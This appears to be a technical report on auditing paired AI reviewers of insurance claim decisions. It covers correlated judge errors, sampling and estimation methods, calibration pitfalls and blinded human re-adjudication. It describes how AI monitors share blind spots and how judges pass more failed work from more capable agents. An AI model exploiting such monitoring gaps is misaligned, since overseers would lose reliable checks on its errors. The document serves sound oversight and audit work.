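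All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9% of the items they all agreed on. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they gave different wrong answers on 22 of these, which a check for agreement would have caught.

People did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled answers, so each simulated annotator was a mixture of many people. The result suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do, but the simulated panels aren't directly comparable to a panel of nine actual models.

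The number of effective votes also depends on the panel's purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a panel of 32 models on samples from the same three collections. The panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes by Kohli's measure, 2.3 to 3.75 when measured by how closely the spread of the models' answers matched the spread of people's answers, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how varied the models' departures from the human answers were.

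None of these numbers gives the insurer its joint miss rate. With two reviewers, the miss rates and the correlation are enough to calculate it, but Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that they aren't enough with three or more. Suppose the insurer buys a third reviewer that also misses 20% of wrong drafts, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Each pair then jointly misses 440 drafts. These figures are consistent with all three reviewers missing the same 440 drafts, but also with there being no draft that all three miss.

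Chen counted how often every model failed on the same problem. All 67 models tested on competition maths got 17 of 330 problems wrong (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. All 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed 5 of 63 (7.9%). Neither voting among the models nor choosing one to trust can give a right answer to these problems, because none of the models has one. The counts are small, so the true rates could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval for the maths problems is 3.0% to 8.1%.

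Chen explains the excess with a simple model in which all reviewers miss certain cases and make independent errors on the rest. For the insurer, miss rates of 20% and correlations of 0.3 would mean that every reviewer misses the same 7% or so of wrong drafts, or 349 a month, and that each misses 14% of the others. Two reviewers would release 440 wrong decisions a month and three would release 362, but adding more could not reduce the total below 349. The third reviewer would stop 78 wrong decisions, but if it flags 2% of correct drafts like the others, staff would also have about 1,800 more correct drafts to read.

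### Choosing reviewers that differ

There is only weak evidence that buying reviewers from different vendors reduces the errors they both miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, using probes like Gulati and Wunder's to judge whether claims were true. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the joint miss rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation again fell but the joint miss rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

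The change was small because about half of the joint misses came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which doesn't depend on the correlation. The mixed pairs also included some less accurate models, though removing these made little difference. At the insurer, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce wrong decisions from 488 to 408. Cutting both miss rates from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce wrong decisions to 342.

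Results from probes may not carry over exactly to an insurer's reviewers, which give written verdicts. Kohli's judges also gave written verdicts, and his results support the same conclusion. The average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. When he kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell to 1.93 votes.

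Choosing models by measuring which ones err differently seems to work better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members. The best swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though they replaced models ranked in the top six with models ranked 15th or lower. The gain would probably be smaller on new cases, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items. Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points on one benchmark. But when he combined models of unequal accuracy by simple majority, the result was usually worse than the best member alone.

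A panel has also helped in a working system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses models to label samples of what its users see. The paper compares individual models with a majority vote of three in two policy areas, using experts' decisions as the correct answers. In one area, the panel found 3 percentage points more of the violations than GPT-5.4 and 9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, with no more false alarms than either. In the other, it found 7 points more than GPT-5.4 and 4 points more than Claude, with slightly more false alarms than GPT-5.4 and fewer than Claude.

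But Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found about 9 points more violations than the panel in both areas. It raised more false alarms but scored higher on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed violations. The voting rule was part of the problem, since two lenient models can outvote a strict one. Under the insurer's rule, where any flag stops a draft, a panel that included Gemini could never miss more than Gemini alone.

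The best evidence that strong models make different errors comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking whether AI agents' work met written criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

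The insurer needs to convert those percentages into correlations before using them. If the overlap means shared errors as a share of all the errors that either model made, two independent reviewers with 20% miss rates would have an overlap of 11%, because 4% of wrong drafts get past both and 36% get past at least one. At a correlation of 0.3, the overlap would be 28%. Overlaps of 16% and 21% would correspond to correlations of about 0.1 and 0.2, or roughly 280 to 340 wrong decisions a month for the insurer. This is only a rough guide because the verifiers' errors also include false alarms, but it is more encouraging than most of the other studies.

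### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Disagreement between reviewers is a useful sign of error. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of items when it was unanimous and on 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. At a correlation of 0.3, the insurer's second reviewer still catches 560 of the 1,000 wrong drafts that the first one misses. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with probes, the two readers disagreed on around 40% of the more accurate one's errors. On the other 60%, both accepted the same false claim.

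Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two statements separately. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do so, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the joint miss rate.

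The minimum can be far below the true figure. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6, but in the other 4, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and look like correct ones. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It works worst on the most consistent models, which an insurer would prefer to buy.

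The researchers also prove that, without the right answers, no such test can show that few errors remain. Two models that consistently accept a false claim give the same verdicts as two models that consistently accept a true one.

For the knee claim, the insurer could ask each reviewer whether the policy covers the scan and, separately, whether the policy excludes it. Contradictory answers would reveal a problem. But two careful reviewers reading a file with no record of physiotherapy would both say that the policy excludes the scan and does not cover it, so the check would not detect a problem. The check also requires pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, which are easy to write for a yes-or-no coverage decision but much harder for a two-page letter that can be wrong in several ways.

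The same paper tests a detector that ranks accepted claims by how likely they are to be shared errors. The detector is a classifier that uses both models' internal activations. The researchers trained it on claims that both models had accepted and that were known to be true or false. On new claims from the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.82. Between 31% and 48% of the claims it ranked in the top tenth were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. An insurer with such a detector could have its staff read the top-ranked tenth of the claims its models agreed on.

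On unfamiliar datasets, the average AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, and for some pairs of models the ranking was worse than chance. The insurer would therefore need to train the detector on its own released claims, after someone had established which of those were wrong. It would also need access to the models' activations, which vendors of closed models generally don't give their customers.

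The second model was unnecessary for this purpose. A detector that read only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that read both, and an ordinary truth probe, trained on true and false claims in general, reached 0.90. The researchers also tried a score that needs no marked examples beyond those used to train the probes. It ranks claims by how close the less certain probe came to changing its verdict. This score beat the detector with one type of probe (0.77 against 0.73) and lost with the other (0.71 against 0.82). It is probably better to spend money on a good detector that reads one model before building anything that compares two. However good the ranking, the insurer still can't use it to work out how many wrong decisions remain among the agreed ones that nobody reads.

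### From benchmarks to insurance claims

None of these studies measured reviewers of insurance claims, so results in practice could be better or worse. Many of Kohli's sentence pairs were ambiguous enough for people to disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been defensible readings. Insurance claims often have clearer answers, but that may not help much. Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, his nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

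Multiple-choice tests probably make shared failure look rarer than it is. At least one of Chen's models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When he removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, they all got the same 10 wrong (12.7%). With options to choose from, some model in a large group will usually guess right. A reviewer that can only accept or flag an output may also guess right, but a model that has to work out the correct payment itself has no options to choose from.

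The setting in Gorbett and colleagues' study was also simpler than an insurer's. Their models gave one-word verdicts on fixed claims, with any step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers note that errors may be more correlated when a model checks text that another model has written. On the other hand, most of the experiments gave every judge the same material and much the same instructions, but the insurer could have one reviewer check the draft against the policy and give another direct access to the hospital's records. For errors like the knee claim, that should help more than changing vendors, although these studies didn't test it.

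Newer models may make more correlated errors and still let fewer wrong decisions through. If each of the insurer's reviewers missed only 5% of wrong drafts and the correlation rose to 0.6, the joint miss rate would be 3.1%, and 155 wrong decisions would go out instead of 440. The second reviewer would then catch 38% of the drafts that the first one missed, down from 56%.

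## How an audit samples released outputs and estimates the errors left

An auditor can estimate how many wrong decisions got past the insurer's reviewers without knowing how correlated the reviewers' mistakes are. The correlation affects how many of the agreed decisions are wrong, but not which ones the auditor draws at random, so the share of wrong decisions in a large random sample will be close to the share in the whole set. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, the agreed set for the month contains 91,640 decisions, of which 440 (0.48%) are wrong, and close to 0.48% of a large random sample will be wrong too.

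Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend random human audits of AI agents for a similar reason: the method's "validity follows from a design the evaluator controls". They prove that the estimate is unbiased if the auditor fixes each case's chance of selection in advance, even when a model used in the estimate is wrong.

The auditor must be able to recognise a wrong decision, since one who spots only half of them will report half the true rate. The log of decisions must also be complete. Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that protection against tampering shows that nobody altered a log, but not that the log is complete. The insurer's auditors should therefore check the log against that month's payments and letters before they sample from it. They should also draw the sample themselves, after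 the decisions are released, so that nobody in the claims department can know in advance which ones they will read.

### How many decisions to read

If a share p of the decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong decision, the auditor sets this to 0.05 and solves for n:

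n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Error correlation | Wrong decisions in the agreed set | Error rate | Decisions to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.22% | 1,368 |
| 0.3 | 440 | 0.48% | 623 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.08% | 275 |

The more errors the reviewers share, the sooner an audit will find one. But a sample of 623 can only show that wrong decisions exist. It is too small to estimate how common they are, because it would contain three on average and the auditor could easily see one or six.

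Auditors can use the same formula to test whether the error rate is below a limit. If the insurer's board will accept a rate of up to 0.1%, the auditors need to read 2,995 decisions and find no errors. At a rate of 0.1% or more, they would have at least a 95% chance of finding an error, so a sample with no errors is good evidence that the rate is lower. At the insurer's actual rate of 0.48%, the chance of such a sample is less than one in a million. However, even an insurer with an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail the test 78% of the time.

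It is usually more useful to estimate the rate. Suppose the auditors read 3,000 decisions and find 14 wrong, which is 0.47%. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how far chance might have moved this figure from the true rate:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share found wrong and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.28% to 0.78%, or 255 to 716 wrong decisions in the month. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is simpler and gives 0.22% to 0.71%. But when errors are rare, this method tends to set both ends too low, which is more dangerous for an insurer than setting them too high.

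Auditing 3,000 claims at an hour each would keep about 19 auditors busy for a month. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many claims. An insurer could instead audit 250 claims a month and report once a year, but it would see only one or two errors in a typical month and could miss a sharp rise in errors in a single month.

The sample size depends very little on how many decisions the insurer releases, as long as the sample is a small part of them. Smaller organisations therefore have to read a larger share of their outputs. If a hospital releases 2,000 letters a month and two are wrong, its error rate is 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those two, its auditors would need to read about 1,550 letters.

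### Pass-or-fail tests in law and accounting

Lawyers have used a similar test for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. Software ranks the documents, and people read only the ones most likely to be relevant. Lawyers then read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of them that is relevant. The insurer's agreed set has also gone unread because software classified it as safe to leave.

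*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents in the pile are relevant. At the insurer's error rate, near 0.5%, the same sample would give a margin of about 0.28 points. A margin of 2 points is useless for a rate that low, so an insurer that asked for one because it sounded strict, or that copied a sample size from another field, could end up sampling far too few claims.

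Elusion can also be low even when a search is poor. The insurer's elusion is 0.48%, yet the reviewers missed 8.8% of all wrong drafts. Lawyers therefore often convert elusion into recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. The insurer can do the same because its staff know that the reviewers caught 4,560 wrong drafts. If the sample implies that 428 more got through, recall is about 91%. The ends of the Wilson interval give estimates of 86% and 95%.

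Some legal teams use a stricter version called "accept on zero", in which they end the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. If it contains any, they use the sample to retrain the software, continue the search and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that the stated confidence no longer holds when a test is repeated until it succeeds. Suppose the insurer's error rate is exactly 0.1% and its auditors run the 2,995-decision test every month. Each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance of at least one pass in a year is 46%. If the insurer reports only the month in which it passed, it will mislead the board.

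A single sample can go wrong in the same way if the auditors check the running results and stop when they look convincing. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a type of interval designed to hold across all the checks together, did so in 99.5%. Confidence sequences are wider, and their guarantee requires a stable error rate, so the insurer would have to start a new one whenever it changed a model. For most insurers, it is simpler to fix the sample size in advance and wait for the result.

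Financial auditors use attribute sampling to check whether staff followed a control, such as getting a second signature on large payments. The auditor decides the largest share of payments that could lack the signature without making the control unreliable. If that share is 5% and the auditor expects to find no exceptions, the formula above gives a sample of 59. If all 59 payments have the signature, the auditor can rely on the control. If one lacks it, the true rate could be as high as 7.8%, and the auditor has to test further.

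A sample of 59 is far too small for the agreed set, where it would contain no wrong decisions about 75% of the time. A more basic danger is testing the wrong attribute. The auditor has to test whether each decision was right. If the auditor instead checked whether both model reviewers had accepted each decision before the insurer released it, every decision in the agreed set would pass, including all 440 wrong ones.

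### Sampling to find errors

A simple random sample is an inefficient way to find errors. The insurer's auditors spent 3,000 hours finding 14 wrong decisions, and about 426 remain. They could find more if they had a score that ranked decisions by risk. The score might draw on the size of the claim, how rarely the relevant policy clause comes up, or a detector like the one Gorbett and colleagues tested. If it placed half of the wrong decisions in the riskiest tenth of the agreed set, the error rate would be 2.4% in that tenth and 0.27% in the rest. The table shows what the auditors could then expect from different ways of splitting a sample of 3,000 decisions between the two groups, chosen at random within each.

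| How auditors choose | From the riskiest tenth | From the rest | Errors found | Margin on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 300 | 2,700 | 14 | ±0.25 points |
| Split for the best estimate | 744 | 2,256 | 24 | ±0.22 points |
| Equal split | 1,500 | 1,500 | 40 | ±0.25 points |
| Riskiest tenth only | 3,000 | 0 | 72 | No overall estimate |

Reading only the riskiest tenth of decisions finds five times as many errors as reading a simple random sample of the same size. But the 2.4% error rate in that tenth can't be used to estimate the errors in the other 82,476 decisions, which contain the remaining 220 errors. The error rate in a sample of complaints or appeals has the same limitation.

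A stratified sample split equally between the riskiest tenth of decisions and the rest finds almost three times as many errors as a simple random sample and estimates the overall rate just as precisely. The raw result of 40 errors in 3,000 decisions, or 1.33%, would overstate the overall rate, so the auditors weight each decision by the inverse of its chance of selection. They read 1,500 of the 9,164 decisions in the riskiest tenth, so each one represents 6.1 decisions. In the rest, each represents 55. If they find 36 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimate is 36 × 6.1 + 4 × 55, or about 440 errors.

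The best split for estimation, called Neyman allocation, takes more decisions from groups that are larger or have a more variable outcome. Each group's share of the sample is proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. The auditors don't know the error rates beforehand, so they would need a pilot sample to estimate them. The gain over uniform random sampling is often small. When Ameur and colleagues simulated such a design, uniform sampling had only 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation. With 20,000 cases, a pilot followed by an adjusted second wave did no better than uniform sampling, but with 500,000 cases it came within 2% of the ideal.

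Weighting keeps the estimate right on average even when the risk score is bad. This is important for shared errors, because a score based on the models' confidence may rank a decision as safe precisely because all the models made the same mistake about it. If the insurer's score were worthless and the errors were spread evenly across both groups, an equal split would still give the right answer on average, but with a margin of 0.32 points instead of 0.25. If the auditors had skipped the low-risk group, they could not have noticed that the score was failing.

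Pinterest samples posts every day to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that picks posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. When it calculates the rate, it divides each sampled post's contribution by that probability. Posts without a score get a middling one so that they can still be selected. At a fixed sample size, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0 to 11.4 in three policy areas. The published results are relative because Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

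The paper also simulates a case where 0.5% of posts break the rules, close to the insurer's error rate. With a sample of 10,000, using the score narrowed the interval by 46%. Squaring the score, which concentrates the sample further on risky posts, narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-risk posts with very large weights dominated the result. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the intervals widened by 27% to 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate.

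Pinterest weights posts by views because a post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody sees. An insurer could weight decisions by the amount of money at stake and estimate the share of money it wrongly paid or refused. That would suit its finance department, but it would be a poor measure of harm to patients, since refusing a cheap scan can do a lot of damage.

### Why the reviewers' overlap cannot replace the sample

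Reading claims is expensive, so the insurer could instead try to estimate the errors left from the wrong drafts it knows each reviewer caught. At a correlation of 0.3, each reviewer caught 4,000 wrong drafts, including 3,440 that both caught. Capture-recapture, the animal-counting method described earlier, puts the total number of wrong drafts at 4,000 × 4,000 ÷ 3,440 = 4,651. The reviewers caught 4,560 between them, so the method implies that they missed 91, when they actually missed 440.

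Chapman's formula, a version of the calculation that reduces bias in small samples, doesn't help. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) writes it as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors the two reviewers caught and m is the number they both caught. The formula also gives 4,651. The usual 95% interval around that figure implies between 69 and 113 missed errors, so the insurer would be confident in a wrong estimate. The random sample would expose the mistake, because if only 91 wrong decisions had gone out, the auditors would have expected about three in their sample of 3,000 rather than 14.

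Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects a team of inspectors has missed. Dependence between inspectors is a known weakness, and Theodoro shows how badly the method can fail because of it. He replayed recorded sessions of AI agents on a test system and used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions the agents had taken. In the main experiment, he simultaneously shut down the components that relayed two of the logs, so both lost records from the same period. The 95% interval for the estimate from those two logs contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low.

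When Theodoro added a record of what the agents had actually changed in the system, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the same 277 runs. (He had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the test system.) The third record helped because it didn't depend on the relays. For the insurer, the closest equivalent might be errors found through hospitals' corrected records, which don't depend on what the model reviewers noticed. But the estimate can still be wrong even with a different kind of record. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the record of changes could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so the failure could not be detected from the result.

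In theory, the verdicts of three reviewers are enough to work out the error rate and each reviewer's accuracy, as long as their mistakes are independent once the right answer is known. Ameur and colleagues also tested this method with simulated judges. As they made the judges more dependent on each other, the average error of the estimate grew from 0.85 to 3.4 percentage points. A random human audit of 10% of cases kept the error below 1 point throughout. An error of 3.4 points would make the estimate worthless to an insurer trying to measure a rate of 0.48%.

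### Using a model to stretch the auditors' work

Auditors could have a third model read the whole agreed set and combine its verdicts with their own. Prediction-powered inference is a method for doing this. It starts with the share of all decisions that the model flags and corrects it using the decisions that the auditors have also read:

estimated error rate = share the model flags in the whole set + share the auditors find wrong in the sample − share the model flags in the sample

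Suppose the third model is as good as the two existing reviewers and its mistakes are equally correlated with theirs. In the simple model from the previous section, it would flag only 78 of the 440 wrong decisions, along with 1,824 (2%) of the correct ones, for a total of 2.08% of the set. In a sample of 3,000, it flags 62 decisions (2.07%) and the auditors find 14 wrong (0.47%). The estimated error rate is 2.08% + 0.47% − 2.07% = 0.48%.

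The model's false alarms cancel out on average, but they add enough noise to widen the margin of error to about 0.55 points, compared with 0.25 if the auditors had ignored the model. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the model's verdicts a weight that depends on how well they match the auditors'. Here the best weight would be about 0.04, and the auditors could read about 17 fewer of the 3,000 claims.

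*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when auditors sample outputs uniformly and use an unbiased method, a model's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the correct ones. If the model is no more accurate than the outputs it judges, r² cannot exceed 0.5, so the model can at most halve the number of labels needed.

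This limit is fairly easy to explain when errors are rare, because r² is then roughly the share of wrong decisions that the model catches times the share of its flags that are right. A model no more accurate than the decisions makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong decisions. Its mistakes are the wrong decisions it misses and its false alarms, so it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches wrong decisions. At most half of its flags are therefore right, and r² is at most about a half even if the model catches every wrong decision.

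That limit is particularly hard to beat in the agreed set because 99.52% of its decisions are right, so a model would have to make fewer than one mistake in 208 decisions. Even then, the saving in human labels might not be large. A model that caught half of the wrong decisions and falsely flagged only one correct decision in 1,000 would be right 99.66% of the time, and it would make 3,000 human labels as useful as about 4,600. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the auditors would still need to read thousands of claims.

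Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. In earlier applications they reviewed, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%. The models in these experiments are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an auditor uses. Better reviewers don't remove the limit either, because they also make the agreed set more accurate, which raises the standard the auditors' model has to meet.

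A different correction comes from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It builds on a 1978 formula by Rogan and Gladen for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result. Written for error rates, the formula is:

error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

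For the insurer's third model, the estimated error rate is (2.0755% − 2%) ÷ (17.7% − 2%) = 0.48%. The auditors estimate the catch rate and false alarm rate from a calibration set of decisions that both people and the model have judged. The method's main advantage is that the calibration set can contain a much larger share of errors than the outputs under audit, as long as the model's two rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference would give a biased estimate with such a set.

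At low error rates, though, the formula is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the auditors put that rate at 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate rises from 0.48% to 1.1%. If they put it at 2.1%, the estimate falls below zero. They would have to check about 75,000 correct decisions to measure the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Weak judges also make the estimate imprecise at other error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that with a judge that was right 60% of the time, this method's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference.

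Lee and colleagues compared their method with having people label a random sample. On comparisons of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labelling alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A judge helps most when about half of the outputs are wrong. By their formula, a judge would have to classify about 99.5% of both correct and wrong decisions correctly to be worth using at the insurer's error rate.

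A model's uncorrected verdicts can be badly misleading when errors are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model falsely flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false alarm rate is no longer negligible.

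Calibrating the insurer's third model on ordinary drafts, where it catches 80% of errors, would save money but underestimate the errors left. Putting 80% into the formula instead of 17.7% gives an error rate of 0.10%, or about 89 wrong decisions. This is close to the 91 from capture-recapture, largely because both calculations assume that errors one reviewer missed are no harder for another to catch. For a usable catch rate, the auditors would need wrong decisions from the agreed set itself, which they can only get by reading it.

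Reusing a calibration for a different model can cause the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mismatch in a reused calibration is divided by the judge's catch rate minus its false alarm rate, so a smaller difference between the two rates produces a larger error. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this difference was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, a shared calibration ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. In a simulated test of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a single correction applied to all of them was wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points, while estimates from a random human audit had a bias of less than 0.3 points.

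As a possible remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's two rates separately for different kinds of output, such as short and long ones. The number of labelled examples needed grows quickly. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' tasks into 48 types and required at least five successes and five failures in each before they trusted the rates. With 600 labelled examples, only 21% of the tasks belonged to a type with enough examples. With 4,800, the share rose to 80%, and the average error was 7.7 points. A random audit of 12% of the tasks had an average error of about 2 points, regardless of the number of calibration examples.

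An upgrade to the drafting model is the most likely reason for an insurer's old calibration to fail. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared successive versions of coding agents, using software tests to determine whether their work was correct. Correcting the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version increased the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Combining fresh human labels with the judges' verdicts was safer, but it narrowed the interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed work when it came from a more capable agent. If the same is true of insurance claims, an upgrade that reduces the number of wrong drafts will also make the remaining ones harder for reviewers to catch, and the insurer will need a new random sample to estimate how many get through.

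## How auditors decide whether an output was right

The estimates in the previous section assume that auditors will recognise a wrong decision when they read it. But two models have already reviewed the same claim without flagging an error, and an auditor who reads the claim the same way may miss the error too. The auditor therefore needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on the models' decisions.

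### Deciding the knee claim again

Suppose the refused MRI scan turns up in the audit sample three months after the insurer sent its letter. A coordinator on the audit team, who won't judge the claim, retrieves the log and the documents the models read. The coordinator also asks the clinic for its current records, in case someone has added to them. Before passing the file on, the coordinator removes the draft, the reviewers' verdicts and scores, the refusal letter, and anything else that reveals the outcome, such as a complaint from the customer. This step, called blinding, protects the auditor from the automation bias that affected doctors in the trials described earlier.

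An auditor who is qualified to decide such claims then makes the decision from scratch, in two stages, under the policy wording that applied on the day. The auditor first works only from the documents that the models had, and refuses the scan because they do not show six weeks of physiotherapy. The coordinator records this answer and then hands over the clinic's records. These show that the customer had finished her physiotherapy before she claimed, so the auditor approves the scan.

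The coordinator compares both answers with the insurer's decision. Because the second answer differs, the claim goes to another auditor, who sees all the evidence but nobody else's answer. If that auditor also approves the scan, the team records a wrong refusal and attributes it to a missing document, because a competent person with the same file made the same decision as the models. If the original file had included the physiotherapy record, the first auditor would probably have approved the scan at the first stage, and the team would have recorded that the models misread the file. The first stage lets the team distinguish these two causes, and without the second it would have counted the refusal as correct.

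Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction for breast cancer in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*. They took 729 confirmed cancers in patients whose previous screening two radiologists had reported as normal, and had experienced radiologists re-examine the earlier images. The panel classed about a quarter of the cancers as missed, meaning they were visible on the earlier images but nobody had acted on them. In the other cases, the signs were too slight to act on or the panel could see no cancer, and it did not count the invisible ones as mistakes. But the panel knew that every patient had cancer, which makes a faint shadow easier to see. The insurer's auditors avoid most of this hindsight by recording their first answer before they see the later evidence.

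An auditor can check a letter to a patient by listing the facts and instructions it should contain and comparing the released letter against that list. Writing a new letter and looking for differences wouldn't work, because a correct letter can be worded in more than one way.

Some reference standards are much firmer than others. Jiang and colleagues had laboratory reports on tissue from each tumour. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used written cases with diagnoses supplied by the case writers. A board of medical professionals had vetted each answer before anyone attempted the case, and 34% of cases had more than one acceptable diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) relied largely on opinion, and only the final diagnosis had a predefined correct answer. Two physicians marked each answer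 on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it, and they had to reconcile marks that differed by more than two points.

The insurer will need all three kinds of standard. An auditor can calculate the right payment for a covered treatment, but two good doctors may disagree about whether a treatment was medically necessary. Before the audit, the team should write down which kinds of claim have more than one acceptable answer. Otherwise it will report differences of opinion as errors, or be tempted to explain away real errors as matters of judgment once it has seen the results.

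### Why a log of approvals is not enough

Checking the log for two acceptances can't show whether a decision was right, as the previous section explained. It is still worth running this check on the whole agreed set, because software can do it cheaply and it would catch any decision issued with a verdict missing or after an unauthorised change of model.

Financial auditors face the same problem when managers review accounts. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organisation for firms that audit public companies, warned that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. It advised auditors to examine how the manager identified and investigated significant differences, and what the manager concluded.

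That advice is hard to apply to the agreed set because the model reviewers raised no differences there to investigate. They may have written reasons for accepting each draft, but a model that misreads a policy can give a fluent explanation based on the misreading. Someone has to decide the claim again to find out whether the reviewers should have objected.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

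Engineers who check safety-critical software divide independence into three kinds. The definitions below come from the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE (2005), which has since issued a newer edition (IEEE, 2025). NASA's software handbook uses the same three categories.

| Independence | What it requires | How the insurer's auditors could lose it |
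|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the system form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools | They have the reviewers' model summarise each claim file |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to examine and how, and reports without needing anyone's approval | The head of claims chooses which month they audit |
| Financial | A separate organisation controls the budget | The claims department pays for the audit and cuts it from 3,000 claims to 300 |

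Financial independence matters most when a project is under strain. In a report on Space Shuttle software, the US National Academies recommended more checking when changes are large and deadlines are critical, but noted that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to check less. An insurer rushing out a new drafting model would face the same pressure.

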